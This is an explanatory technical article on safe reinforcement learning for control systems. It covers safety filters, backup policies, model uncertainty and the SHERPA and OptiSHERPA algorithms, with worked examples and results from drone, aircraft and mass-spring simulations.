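# Model uncertainty, backup policies and safety interventions in safe reinforcement learning control

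## Learning controllers, uncertain models and backup policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, finds out by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Control engineers use it to obtain controllers for machines whose behaviour they know only roughly, such as small drones or aircraft of unusual design. Safe reinforcement learning control deals with systems where a bad action can break something. One common arrangement puts a safety filter between the learner and the machine. The filter allows an action if the machine can still return to safety afterwards, and otherwise replaces it. This check requires a model of the machine, but engineers tend to use learning when they lack an accurate one. If the model is very uncertain, the filter replaces actions often, and the learner may never collect the measurements that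 would reduce the uncertainty.

### The control loop and the need to explore

The machine and its controller form a loop that runs in time steps. At each step, sensors measure the state x, the numbers that describe the system at that moment. For a drone, these are position, velocity, attitude and rotation rates. The controller then applies an input u, such as the thrust of the four rotors. The policy is the rule that assigns an input to each state. The system then moves to a new state, and the learner receives a reward, a number that scores the step, such as the negative squared distance from a planned path. The learner looks for the policy with the largest expected return. The return is the sum R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, where R₁, R₂ and so on are the coming rewards and the factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

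To find that policy, the learner has to explore by trying inputs whose consequences it has not yet seen, rather than only repeating what has worked so far. It also has to visit all parts of the state space often enough to compare them. Pollack (2019), in *Safe Curriculum Learning for Primary Flight Control*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, names two obstacles to doing this on an aircraft. Learning takes very large amounts of data, especially when the state and the input have many components, and the agent may damage itself or its surroundings while learning.

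A simulation can be restarted after a crash, but a crash on a real machine can end learning altogether. Pollack therefore defines safe learning as avoiding fatal states, such as critical damage, that prevent any further meaningful learning. The system must avoid these states for the agent's whole lifetime, including the first minutes of training, when the policy is at its worst. A penalty for crashing does not meet this requirement, because the learner would have to crash to receive it.

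### Uncertain constants and bounding models

Engineers often know the form of a system's equations but not the values of some constants, such as a mass, a spring stiffness or a drag coefficient. If they know each of these constants only within a range, the system has parametric uncertainty. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, write such a system as x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k); θ), where k counts the time steps, f is a function of known form and θ collects the unknown constants. This uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that it comes from a lack of data and shrinks as data arrive. Uncertainty from wind gusts and sensor noise remains however long engineers measure.

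For a given state and input, a bounding model uses the range of constants to predict a set of next states. The set is meant to contain the true next state for every parameter value in the range. To predict several steps ahead, the computation starts each step from the whole set returned by the previous one, so the set tends to grow. Any method built on such a model depends on the range being right, so Pollack requires the real dynamics to lie within the model's bounds. Wabersich and Zeilinger instead start from a probability distribution over θ, and call operation safe if the system stays within all its limits at all times with at least a chosen probability. A filter with this kind of guarantee is allowed to fail occasionally, while one that relies on a correct bounding model is not allowed to fail at all, which matters when comparing figures from the two kinds of study.

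### Safe sets, backup policies and safety filters

The limits on a system's state define its constraint set, but a system inside that set may already be unable to avoid leaving it. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, use the running example of a model car that must stay on a race track at between 0.1 and 1.5 metres per second and can brake at no more than 1 metre per second squared. If the car is one centimetre from the barrier and heading straight at it at full speed, it still satisfies every constraint, but no permitted input can prevent the collision. According to *Human-AI Safety* (2024), the fundamental problem of safety-critical control is that an action that appears to break no limit now can lead to states from which failure is unavoidable.

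The safe set contains the states from which some admissible control keeps the system within its limits for all future time. Once inside the set, the system can always remain there, a property called control invariance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) includes a proof that no policy can guarantee that the system stays within its limits for all time if it starts outside the largest such set.

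Finding the largest safe set takes a lot of computation for systems with many state variables, so many methods rely on a backup policy. This is a control law or input sequence that brings the system from its current state to states known to be safe, without breaking a limit on the way. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, require the policy to keep the system inside a small terminal set once it is there, and to steer it there from surrounding states within a fixed time. A drone's backup policy could be to brake and then hover. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) also allows a return to safe states that the system has visited before. A designer can compute one backup policy for the whole operating region in advance, or have a program search for a short backup sequence from the system's current state, as the flight-control algorithm SHERPA does.

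The safety filter uses the backup policy to check the learner's proposed inputs. Wang and colleagues divide the filter into three parts: a fallback policy, a monitor that checks whether a proposed input preserves safety, and an intervention scheme that overrides the input if it does not. The scheme can switch to the fallback or apply the admissible input closest to the proposal. Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive safety filter makes the smallest possible modification and carries a planned backup trajectory from step to step. They compare the filter to a driver-assistance system that can overrule a student driver. Because the system only has to keep the car safe, they expect it to be easier to design than a good driver.

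An intervention occurs each time the filter changes or replaces the learner's input. The intervention rate is the share of time steps with an intervention, although some studies count episodes (whole training runs from start to reset) instead. Kim and colleagues define the filter-inactive set as the states in which the filter leaves the proposed input unchanged. A larger inactive set means fewer interventions.

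Some interventions are unnecessary because a safety method forbids safe behaviour that it cannot certify, which is called conservatism. Uncertain constants are one cause. Kim and colleagues identify another that persists even with a perfect model. Safety filters often check whether the backup manoeuvre would succeed, rather than whether the learner's own policy would stay safe without intervention. A filter with a poor backup is therefore more restrictive.

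### Safety and stability

Here, safety means that the system never breaks its limits, and stability means that its state settles at a target and returns there after a small push. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the contrast to the computer scientist Leslie Lamport, who introduced safety for computer programs in 1977. Safety requires that bad things do not happen, and its counterpart, liveness, which includes stability, requires that good things eventually do.

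A drone that wanders about a netted hall for an hour and never touches the net is safe but not stable. A system can also be stable but not safe. Suppose a mass on a spring starts at rest at 0 metres, with its resting point at 0.9 metres and a wall at 1 metre. If the damping is a fifth of the minimum needed to prevent oscillation, the mass's calculated path reaches about 1.37 metres, past the wall, before settling at 0.9.

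Stability and safety proofs use different functions. A Lyapunov function is an energy-like function of the state whose decrease along trajectories proves stability. A control barrier function h is non-negative on a safe set, and some admissible input must keep its rate of change at or above −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The closer the system gets to the edge of the set, where h is zero, the more slowly h may decrease, and at the edge it may not decrease at all. Ames and colleagues explain that a Lyapunov function is a poor substitute because it would also confine the system to every smaller sublevel set it enters. A system close to the target could then never move away again, which an exploring learner has to do.

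A safety filter does not have to provide stability. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) shows how to add it and notes when it may be unnecessary. Staying within the limits may be enough while engineers collect data to identify a vehicle's parameters, but lane keeping also requires convergence to a reference path.

### What the data must contain

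Measurements narrow a parameter range only if the parameter has a visible effect on them. Hovering perfectly still in calm air, a drone gives away nothing about its drag. Excitation is movement varied enough for the unknown parameters to be estimated from the data. Its formal version, persistent excitation, uses the regressor φ, the vector of measured quantities that multiply the unknown parameters in the model. Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence*, call the data persistently exciting if there are a window length N and a number α > 0 (unrelated to the function α above) such that, for every starting time k,

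φₖφₖᵀ + φₖ₊₁φₖ₊₁ᵀ + … + φₖ₊ₙ₋₁φₖ₊ₙ₋₁ᵀ ≥ αI, with n = N.

Here I is the identity matrix. The inequality means that every window of N steps contains at least an amount α of information about every parameter and every combination of parameters.

Accurate predictions do not show that the data are persistently exciting. Oveissi and Goel point out that the one-step prediction error of the standard recursive least-squares estimator goes to zero whether or not they are. In their simulation of a system with six unknown parameters, the estimates remained wrong when the input was a sum of two sine waves, because six parameters require three distinct frequencies. Adding random noise to the same input brought the estimates to the true values, but a permanent probing signal worsens tracking and uses control effort.

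In *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control with Persistent Excitation Conditions*, Lu and Cannon (2022) treat regulation and excitation as competing aims, and their method injects excitation while still satisfying the constraints. After each measurement, their estimator discards the parameter values that are inconsistent with it, so the set of possible values can shrink but never grow.

### A worked example

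A system with one state and one unknown constant is enough to show how these pieces act on each other. Let

x' = a·x + u,

where x' is the next state. The state must satisfy |x| ≤ 1, the actuator can deliver |u| ≤ 0.4, and the designer knows only that a lies in 1.2 ± d. At a = 1.2 the state grows by a fifth at every step if the controller does nothing, a little like a stick that someone is balancing upright.

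The safe set is an interval [−r, r]. Suppose the state is at some positive x. The worst case is a = 1.2 + d, and the strongest correction is u = −0.4, which gives x' = (1.2 + d)x − 0.4. This is no larger than x exactly when (0.2 + d)x ≤ 0.4. Above x = 0.4/(0.2 + d) the state can therefore keep growing whatever the controller does. Below that value the law u = −(0.2 + d)x is a working backup for any d up to 1: it stays within the actuator's range, and it multiplies the state by a factor between 1 − 2d and 1, so |x| never increases. Together with the limit |x| ≤ 1 this gives

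r = min(1, 0.4/(0.2 + d)).

If a is at its maximum, this backup holds the state where it is, which is safe but does not bring the state to zero.

The filter now has to check whether a proposed input keeps the next state inside [−r, r] for every possible a. The next state equals 1.2x + u plus an unknown part (a − 1.2)x, which can be anything between −d|x| and d|x|. The bounding model is thus an interval with its centre at 1.2x + u and a half-width of d|x|, and the filter admits u if

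|1.2x + u| + d|x| ≤ r.

At x = 0.5 the condition becomes |0.6 + u| ≤ r − 0.5d. The lower side never matters, because only an input below −0.6 could violate it. The upper side gives u ≤ r − 0.5d − 0.6. If the learner's proposals are spread uniformly over the input range from −0.4 to 0.4, the blocked share is the distance from this bound up to 0.4, divided by the range's width of 0.8.

| d | r | Largest admitted input at x = 0.5 | Share of proposals blocked |
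|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.35 | 6.25% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.30 | 12.5% |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 43.75% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.40 | all but one input |

Raising d from 0.2 to 0.3 more than triples the blocked share, because two effects now add up. The spread of the prediction removes 0.15 from the input range, or 18.75% of it, and the shrinking of the safe interval from 1 to 0.8 removes another 0.2, or 25%. At d = 0.6, the state 0.5 lies on the edge of the safe interval, and full correction is the only input left.

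How much of this is conservatism depends on the true value of a, which the designer does not know. At d = 0.3, if the true a is 1.2, every blocked input was harmless, since even u = 0.4 leads only to x' = 1, and the actuator can still bring the state back from there. If the true a is 1.5, every blocked input would have led out of the true safe set. The filter blocks the same inputs in both cases. A range that is too narrow is worse than one that is too wide. With d = 0.2 and a true value of 1.7, which is outside the assumed range, the filter allows u = 0.3 at x = 0.5, and the next state is 1.15.

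### From uncertainty to data and back

Three links connect the uncertainty to the learner's data, and each can be strong or weak independently of the others.

Greater model uncertainty, meaning a wider range of constants, can leave fewer states with a certified backup. In the example, r stays at 1 up to d = 0.2 because the actuator has strength to spare. Beyond that, r falls steadily, and at d = 0.6 half of the interval within the limits has no certified backup.

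How often the filter intervenes also depends on the quality of the backup and on where the learner spends its time. If the backup may use only 0.3 of the available 0.4, the states it can certify at d = 0.3 shrink to |x| ≤ 0.6, and the share of proposals blocked at x = 0.5 rises from 44% to 69% with no change in the uncertainty. Even with an exact model (d = 0), the filter blocks 75% of proposals at x = 1. Close to x = 0, it blocks none even at d = 0.3. An intervention rate alone is therefore a poor measure of model uncertainty.

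Interventions in turn affect the data used to reduce model uncertainty. Suppose that the filter acts on the exact present state, but the record of the next state is accurate only to within 0.05. Solving the equation for a gives a = (x' − u)/x, with an error of at most 0.05/|x|. One reading at x = 0.5 fixes a to within ± 0.1, while a reading at x = 0.1 fixes it only to within ± 0.5. At x = 0, a has no effect on the next state. If d is initially 0.3 and the reading at x = 0.5 is centred on 1.2, the range shrinks to ± 0.1 and the blocked share falls from 44% to about 6%. With other measurement errors and a true value of 1.2, the share ends up between 0 and 12.5%. A centred reading at x = 0.1 is compatible with everything from 0.7 to 1.7, which includes the whole of the old range, so it changes nothing. Many such readings would eventually narrow the range, but only if the measurement errors sometimes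 come close to their extremes. Lu and Cannon need a similar assumption about disturbances to prove that the range shrinks to the true value.

The filter affects these readings by changing the next state. Suppose the true a is 1.2, d is 0.3, and the learner proposes u = 0.4 at x = 0.5. Without a filter, the state would move to 1, where a reading is accurate to ± 0.05. A filter that applies the nearest admissible input, 0.05, moves the state to 0.65, where a reading is accurate to ± 0.077. A filter that switches to the backup law applies −0.25 and moves the state to 0.35, where a reading is accurate only to ± 0.14, worse than the reading already taken at 0.5. Both filters intervene equally often at x = 0.5, but only the first makes the learner's next reading more accurate than the one it already has.

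This is not a trap as long as the sensor is accurate, because informative states then lie well inside the safe interval. With a recording error of 0.27 instead of 0.05, a centred reading would narrow the range ± 0.3 only when |x| exceeds 0.9, which is outside the safe interval's limit of 0.8. Oveissi and Goel observe that, for probing signals in general, estimates that have not converged before the excitation dies out cannot converge afterwards. Their analysis doesn't include a safety filter, so it supports this last point only indirectly.

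## Searching for backup policies at run time with SHERPA

To compute a backup policy in advance, an engineer has to know before the first run how to bring the system to safety from anywhere in its operating region. This may be unrealistic for a new aircraft with poorly known dynamics. *SHERPA* (Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues, 2015) presented an early method that needs no precomputed policy. Its Safety Handling Exploration with Risk Perception Algorithm looks for a new backup at every time step while the learner runs. The journal version, *Safe Exploration Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues, 2018), describes these backups as temporary safety functions and adds a second algorithm, OptiSHERPA, for systems on which the search does not work well enough.

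### Fatal and lead-to-fatal states

A fatal state is one in which the agent meets an unacceptable condition. In *A novel approach with safety metrics for real-time exploration of uncertain environments*, Mannucci, van Kampen and colleagues (2016) deliberately keep this definition broad, including crashes, an empty battery and injury to a person. A lead-to-fatal state is not itself fatal, but every possible trajectory from it ends in a fatal state, as with the model car about to hit the barrier. Researchers working on robot obstacle avoidance already used the same idea, calling these inevitable collision states.

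Lead-to-fatal states lie outside the safe set as defined earlier. In Pollack's account of SHERPA, the "safe state space" contains all non-fatal states, including the lead-to-fatal ones, so it is larger than the safe set. Using the term "non-fatal states" for this larger set avoids confusing the two.

SHERPA detects nearby fatal states through limited risk perception, a function W(x) that equals 1 if there is a fatal state within a certain region around the current state x, and 0 otherwise. A distance sensor can supply this signal. The designer has to know what kinds of danger exist, such as hitting a wall, but not where the walls are. Whenever W(x) is 0, SHERPA adds the whole region to its list of known non-fatal states, so the list grows as the system moves. No sensor can detect a lead-to-fatal state in this way, because the danger depends on the system's future states rather than its current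 surroundings.

### The closeness condition and the search

To avoid lead-to-fatal states, SHERPA uses the system's history. If every step so far came with a backup, the system has a known way onward from each state it has visited. A plan that ends close to one of these states should therefore also leave the system with a way onward.

The bounding model in SHERPA uses intervals. It gives a lower and an upper bound for every component of the next state, so the predicted set is a box. Let [xₖ₊ᵢ] be the box predicted for i steps ahead. An input sequence that takes m steps is a backup if it meets two conditions. All the boxes [xₖ₊₁], …, [xₖ₊ₘ] must lie among the known non-fatal states. In addition, for every state x in the last box there must be a visited state xₚ such that

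x − xₚ ∈ [ε],

where [ε] is a chosen interval around zero for each component. This second requirement is the closeness condition. A sequence that ends near an equilibrium, a state in which the system can rest, also qualifies.

At each time step the search goes as follows:

1. The learner proposes an input.
2. The bounding model predicts the box of next states.
3. If part of the box lies outside the known non-fatal states, SHERPA rejects the input and tries another.
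4. Otherwise SHERPA draws random input sequences and predicts where each would lead, starting from the whole box.
5. If one of the sequences is a backup, SHERPA stores it and applies the input.
6. If none is, SHERPA tries another input. Once it has used up its allowance of inputs, it executes the backup that it stored at the previous step.

The stored backup still works at this point, because SHERPA computed it for a box that contains the current state. While the system follows it, SHERPA looks for the next backup, starting from the box where the system should arrive.

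According to Pollack, this procedure guarantees safety with probability one if all predicted trajectories stay among the non-fatal states and avoid the lead-to-fatal ones. The closeness condition only approximately ensures that they avoid lead-to-fatal states, because the system may reach a state near a visited one with slightly too much speed to follow the same path from there. Pollack describes a trade-off in choosing [ε]. With a narrow interval, the search rarely succeeds before reaching its limit, while a wide one admits backups that end too far from visited states.

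SHERPA also intervenes when its random search misses a backup that exists, which has little to do with danger. The algorithm treats a failed search the same way as the absence of any backup.

### How uncertainty uses up the search

The worked example x' = a·x + u, with a in 1.2 ± d, shows how fast the boxes grow. In one step, a predicted interval [l, h] of positive states turns into

[(1.2 − d)l + u, (1.2 + d)h + u].

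The interval's width grows from h − l to 1.2(h − l) + d(h + l). The factor 1.2 comes from the system's instability, and the second term comes from the uncertain constant. The input u shifts the interval but cannot narrow it at that step.

Suppose the state is 0.5, the only stored state is the resting point 0, and the closeness interval is ±0.1. Even with an exact model, one step can't bring the state close enough to 0, because the strongest correction leads to 0.2. The search therefore draws sequences of two inputs, each uniformly from the range −0.4 to 0.4, and makes up to 30 attempts.

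| d | Narrowest predicted interval after two steps | Share of sequences that are backups | Chance of finding one in 30 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.2% | 72% |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 2.3% | 51% |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.55% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0% | 0% |

Up to d = 0.1, more tries would help. Beyond d = 0.125, no amount of computing produces a backup, because even the narrowest interval is wider than the permitted 0.2 and a longer sequence only widens it.

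Yet at d = 0.2 every state within the limits belongs to the safe set. The search fails because it fixes both inputs in advance. A controller that applied −0.4, measured the new state and then applied −1.2 times that state would end within 0.06 of zero for every possible a. Some later filters include feedback in their predictions for this reason. Storing more states would also help, because a backup may end at any of them.

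The first row matters as well. With a perfect model, the search still fails 28% of the time.

### Ranking inputs with OptiSHERPA

OptiSHERPA is based on the observation that the least bad input available is better than none. It keeps SHERPA's bounding model and risk perception but drops the closeness condition. It scores a fixed number of input sequences, including the one the learner intends to follow, instead of accepting or rejecting them. It then applies the first input of the sequence with the best score.

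As long as the sensor perceives no danger, the score is a distance. If a predicted box has centre c and half-widths w, its distance from a visited state xₚ is

‖(xₚ − c) ∘ v‖ + ρ‖w ∘ v‖,

where ∘ multiplies vectors component by component, v weights the components by risk, and ρ < 1 sets how much the size of the box counts. OptiSHERPA adds up the distances along the trajectory and prefers the smallest total. An uncertain prediction thus costs a sequence some points without ruling it out.

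OptiSHERPA switches to an evasion metric near danger. The designer divides the state space into regions and gives each a weight. Pollack uses 1 for known non-fatal states, 10 for unknown states and 1,000 for fatal ones. OptiSHERPA multiplies each region's weight by its overlap with the predicted trajectory, adds the results, and chooses the sequence with the lowest sum.

This approach gives up the safety guarantee, because the best evasive sequence may still overlap the fatal region and may not lead to a state from which the system can continue.

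### The quadrotor and the aircraft

In the 2018 simulations, SHERPA kept a simplified quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, out of dangerous states. Mannucci and colleagues applied OptiSHERPA to aircraft altitude control, which has more complex dynamics.

Their 2016 paper gives detailed figures for a related method on two similar tasks. The method divides the state space into tiles, works out in advance which tiles each input can lead to, and ranks short constant commands by one of two metrics. The operative metric favours tiles that the system has explored or that the sensor has shown to be non-fatal. The proximity metric favours tiles close to visited states, much like OptiSHERPA's distance.

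The quadrotor flew in a room of 10 by 10 metres and received a warning within 2.5 metres of a wall. The controller had only ranges for the acceleration (0.24 to 0.6 metres per second squared) and the turning rate (45 to 60 degrees per second). A run counted as a success if it lasted 300 steps of half a second each. Runs with random inputs lasted 19.3 steps on average. Every run succeeded with the operative metric, compared with 44% with the proximity metric.

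In the aircraft task, the controller moved the elevator, the control surface that pitches the nose up or down. It had to keep the altitude within 80 feet of its starting value and avoid a stall for 600 steps of 0.1 seconds each. Only the elevator's effect was uncertain, by ±5%. With the operative metric, 15.7% of runs succeeded, compared with 22% with the proximity metric.

The task with the smaller parameter uncertainty had the worse results. Mannucci and colleagues attribute this to the indirect response of altitude to the elevator. The elevator changes the pitch rate, which changes the angle of attack, then the flight path, and finally the altitude. Their controller looked at most five steps, or half a second, ahead, and a slow descent appears harmless over that time. In one run with the operative metric, every available prediction had become unsafe after about 13.5 seconds. The controller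 then picked inputs at random and soon failed.

Uncertainty still limits how far ahead it is useful to look. The commands are short because the predicted sets of tiles grow with each step and soon become uninformative. Using tiles adds to this growth, since each prediction has to start from every state in a tile. A system that reacts slowly needs long predictions, which are the most affected by uncertainty.

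The proximity metric could also stop exploration. If the quadrotor happened to begin with a turn, the controller safely kept turning for the rest of the run. A rule that rewards closeness to visited states can keep the system in a small part of the state space, where it produces the same measurements repeatedly.

### Pollack's mass-spring-damper experiments

Pollack tested SHERPA and OptiSHERPA on a simpler machine, a simulated chain of masses connected by springs and dampers, with an actuator on each mass. The learner had to make the system follow a reference signal. The three-mass chain has six state variables, and its innermost spring is unstable, so it needs constant control. The one-mass chain has two state variables and is stable by itself. Each run lasted at most 20 seconds, or 2,000 steps, and started from random positions within 0.2 metres of rest. A distance sensor on the outer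 mass detected danger up to 0.2 metres away.

The learner used Q-learning, which estimates the return of every combination of state and input and picks the best input. For three masses, this estimate is a quadratic function with 66 coefficients.

Pollack built the bounding model by widening every entry of the system's two matrices by the same percentage in both directions, so the true system always lies within the model. The percentage is a random number between zero and a maximum. A label such as "25%" is therefore strictly the upper limit of the uncertainty, although Pollack treats it as ± 25% in the discussion. The model stays the same throughout a run. The learner's data improve its policy and SHERPA's memory but don't narrow the uncertainty, and Pollack recommends updating the model online as future work.

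#### SHERPA with an exact model

In the first experiment, SHERPA had an exact model of the three-mass chain (0% uncertainty). At each step it could try 10 inputs, with 30 random backup sequences for each. A backup held its input constant for 20 steps at a time and lasted at most 60 steps. It had to end with every position within 0.1 metres, and every velocity within 0.1 metres per second, of the values in a stored state.

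Only 2 of 10 runs reached the full 20 seconds. In the crashed run that Pollack describes in detail, SHERPA executed backups throughout because it had used up its tries, although it hardly ever detected danger. During each backup it had time for 60 × 30 × 10 = 18,000 further attempts to find the next one, which was often enough. When these attempts eventually failed, SHERPA repeated the last input, which took the chain into a lead-to-fatal state and then into a crash.

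With one mass and the same settings, the search worked. In the run Pollack shows, a fast random start triggered one backup at the beginning. After that, SHERPA verified every input the learner proposed, and the learner quickly converged to the optimal control law.

Finding a backup is hard even with a perfect model, partly because there are so many possible sequences. Pollack allowed five force levels per actuator, from −5 to 5 newtons. With one actuator and three blocks, there are 5³ = 125 full-length sequences, so 300 tries per step are plenty. With three actuators, there are 125 combinations for each block and almost two million sequences, so even 18,000 tries cover less than 1% of them.

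The closeness condition also becomes harder to meet as the number of state variables grows. If a random sequence had a one-in-five chance of ending close enough to a given stored state in each component, independently of the others, it would succeed once in 25 tries with two components and once in 15,625 with six. The real components depend on each other, so these figures only illustrate the scale of the effect. Pollack's program also saved only one state in ten, which left few stored states to aim for. Half a second into a run, it had about five, plus the equilibrium.

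Finally, a backup had only 0.6 seconds to bring all three masses back, and a force changes a mass's velocity before its position. Without suitable inputs, the unstable spring drives the masses further away.

These failures, which did not come from uncertain parameters, show that the search alone can cause a high intervention rate and that a filter can make a system less safe. Pollack notes that the learner had already found the optimal control law and could have kept the chain stable by itself, but SHERPA's attempts to verify this prevented the learner from taking control.

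#### OptiSHERPA at 1% and 25%

OptiSHERPA ran 25 times on the three-mass chain at each of two levels of uncertainty. It compared 20 random sequences with the learner's own. To save computation, it made this comparison only at every tenth step unless the sensor detected danger.

| Filter | Masses | Model uncertainty | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHERPA | 3 | 0% | 10 | 2 runs without a crash |
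| SHERPA | 1 | 0% | 10 | the run described was safe throughout |
| OptiSHERPA | 3 | 1% | 25 | 40% of runs without a crash |
| OptiSHERPA | 3 | 25% | 25 | under 10% of runs without a crash |

Only the last two rows isolate the effect of uncertainty, because the SHERPA runs used a different algorithm. The system crashed in 15 of 25 runs at 1% uncertainty and in at least 23 of 25 at 25%. A Fisher exact test comparing 10 safe runs with 2 gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.02, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The two levels are not enough to tell whether safety declines steadily between them or drops sharply at some point, as it does in the small example above.

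Even the result at 1% is poor. Pollack attributes this to the chain's many state variables, as before, and to evasive manoeuvres that are not necessarily safe. OptiSHERPA applies only the first input of the best sequence and then chooses again. Together, first inputs from different sequences can take the system into a lead-to-fatal state that none of those sequences would have entered. Greater uncertainty probably also makes the ranking less useful, because large boxes overlap the fatal region whatever the input.

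#### Interventions and learning

Pollack's thesis does not report how often the filter intervened at either level of uncertainty, and it shows the learning errors only in graphs, without values. It does describe one successful OptiSHERPA run at 1% uncertainty. In the first half, while the policy was still unstable, the filter replaced the learner's input most of the time. In the second half, it accepted the input more and more often.

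Part of this change was built into the filter. At the start, OptiSHERPA had to accept the learner's sequence if it ranked among the best 25%, and this threshold rose by 0.05% at every step. If these are percentage points, the threshold reached 100% after 1,500 of the 2,000 steps, and for the last five seconds OptiSHERPA had to accept every proposal unless the sensor perceived danger. The falling intervention rate is therefore weak evidence that the learner became safer.

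In the SHERPA runs on three masses, frequent interventions meant that the learner almost never had control, but it still got enough data to learn the optimal law. Q-learning can use data from inputs that another controller chose, and SHERPA's random backups, with forces of up to 5 newtons on each mass, probably provided plenty of excitation. The task was also easy to learn from such data, since the chain is linear and a quadratic function can represent the return exactly. By contrast, the quadrotor that kept turning stayed safe, but its measurements became repetitive because the safety metric favoured familiar states.

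## Easing the backup search with a curriculum and an identified model

The three-mass chain crashed in most runs under SHERPA even though the model was exact. Two later studies from Delft made the backup search easier. *Safe Curriculum Learning for Optimal Flight Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Pollack and van Kampen, 2020) gave the filter a control law that the learner had already acquired on simpler versions of the task. *Safe Curriculum Learning for Linear Systems with Parametric Unknowns* (De Buysscher, Pollack and van Kampen, 2022) kept this idea and added a program that estimates the model while the system runs, so engineers do not have to supply parameter ranges in advance.

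### Learning in stages

In curriculum learning, a learner works through a series of increasingly difficult tasks and starts each one with what it learned in the one before. For the three-mass chain, the series begins with a single mass and adds another at each stage. The designer chooses a mapping that carries the learned numbers over to the larger system. A greedy mapping also copies what the learner knows about the old masses to the new one. In Pollack's tests, this sped up learning but could make the chain unstable early in a new stage.

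Safe curriculum learning adds a safety filter. With a single mass, the filter has few input sequences to search, so it finds backups easily and the learner can discover a stabilising law without crashing. If this law also stabilises the next, larger system, the state stays close to the target and the filter has fewer emergencies to handle. The filter stays on because the law is not guaranteed to work once it is mapped to the larger system.

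Few real machines have versions with one, two and three masses, and Pollack considers such a series infeasible for many physical systems. The alternative is to use the full system from the start and let an existing controller, called the supervisor, operate the actuators that the learner has not yet taken over. This worked on the chain with a well-tuned supervisor, but a poorly tuned one led to more crashes.

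In a first test, Pollack added the one-two-three-mass curriculum to the earlier experiments with SHERPA and OptiSHERPA and left both filters unchanged.

| Filter | Model uncertainty | Safe runs without curriculum | Safe runs with curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHERPA | 0% | 2 of 10 | none |
| OptiSHERPA | 1% | 40% | all |
| OptiSHERPA | 25% | under 10% | over 70% |

Each OptiSHERPA figure comes from 25 runs. For SHERPA with the curriculum, the thesis reports 10 runs in the text but 25 in a caption.

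The curriculum helped OptiSHERPA a great deal, but uncertainty still affected safety. If 18 of the 25 runs at 25% uncertainty were safe, compared with 25 of 25 at 1%, a two-sided Fisher exact test gives a p-value of about 0.01. SHERPA did not benefit, and Pollack suspects this was because its memory held too few states. At the start of a new stage, the larger system has visited hardly any states near which a backup could end. Pollack suggests filling the memory with converted states from the previous stage. This would weaken the guarantee, because nobody has shown that the new system can safely reach a state it has never visited.

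Pollack reports that the same curriculum had no crashes without any filter. In these simulations, therefore, the chain stayed safe mainly because of the inherited policy, and the crashes at 25% probably occurred because poor predictions led the filter to override a good policy.

### Putting the learned policy into the prediction

SHERPA's original search fixes its inputs in advance. In Pollack and van Kampen's version, the learner's current policy is part of the predictive model and reacts to each predicted state, so differences between the possible systems have less chance to grow.

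The system x' = a·x + u shows how much the choice of feedback law can matter. Suppose that a lies in 1.2 ± 0.25, the state starts at 0.3, and a backup must end within 0.1 of zero after three steps. With no input, the possible end states range from 0.26 to 0.91. With u = −0.4x, they range from 0.05 to 0.35, so some still miss the target. With u = −1.2x, every possible system ends within 0.005 of zero, so the filter has a backup without any search.

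The method therefore depends on starting with a good policy. If a learner starts directly on the hardest task, its policy does almost nothing, and the predicted system is as unstable as the real one. A curriculum provides a stabilising policy before the filter has to use it.

### The three-mass experiment

Pollack and van Kampen tested the new search on a chain of three masses. The task was to bring all the masses to rest while keeping the outer one within fixed limits. One spring had a negative stiffness of −3 newtons per metre, so it pushed its mass away from the rest position. The learner had two neural networks, an actor that served as the policy and a critic that estimated the total future cost of a state under that policy. The cost of each step was 25 times the sum of the squared positions plus the sum of the squared forces.

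In Pollack's thesis, the three spring constants and three damping constants were known only to within ±25%. Interval predictions widen quickly under such uncertainty, partly because a box of states includes combinations, such as the highest position with the highest velocity, that no single system may ever reach. The filter therefore made its predictions with 10 complete models drawn from the ±25% range. At each step it could try up to 5 inputs, with at most 10 backup attempts for each, compared with 10 inputs and 30 attempts in the earlier SHERPA runs. A backup lasted between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds and had to end within 0.1 metres and 0.2 metres per second of a visited state. Pollack chose these low limits to save computation, but the program still ran slower than real time.

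The experiment compared three set-ups over 25 trials each. Policy error is the root-mean-square difference between learned and optimal inputs, divided by the root mean square of the optimal inputs. An untrained policy, which outputs almost zero, has an error of 1. Pollack plots the violations and errors without listing their values, so the comparison can only be qualitative.

| Set-up | Violations of the limits | Policy error |
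|---|---|---|
| No filter, no curriculum | many at first, few by the end | fell from 1 with each policy update |
| SHERPA alone | fewer, especially early on | fell more slowly |
| SHERPA with curriculum | considerably fewer than in both other set-ups | similar to the set-up without a filter, but with more spread between trials |

SHERPA alone often reached its limit of attempts without finding a backup. Only a small share of possible control sequences keeps this chain safe, and the untrained policy did not help the search. If one sequence in a hundred were a backup, 50 attempts would find one only about 40% of the time. With the curriculum, the learner entered the third stage with a policy that was already close to optimal and that stabilised both the chain and the models used for prediction.

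Interventions also slowed learning, because the learner could not use the data from them. The critic learns from the rule that the future cost of a state equals the cost of the next step plus the future cost of the state that follows. This rule describes the policy only if the policy chose the input. In the small system with a = 1.2 and the same cost formula, the policy u = −1.2x moves the state from 0.3 to zero in one step, at a total cost of 2.38. Suppose the filter instead applies −0.06, which holds the state at 0.3. The step costs 2.25 and the future cost of 0.3 is still 2.38, so the critic would record 4.63 for a policy whose cost is 2.38. A learner that can use only data from its own current policy is called on-policy. The Q-learning in Pollack's earlier experiments did not have this restriction.

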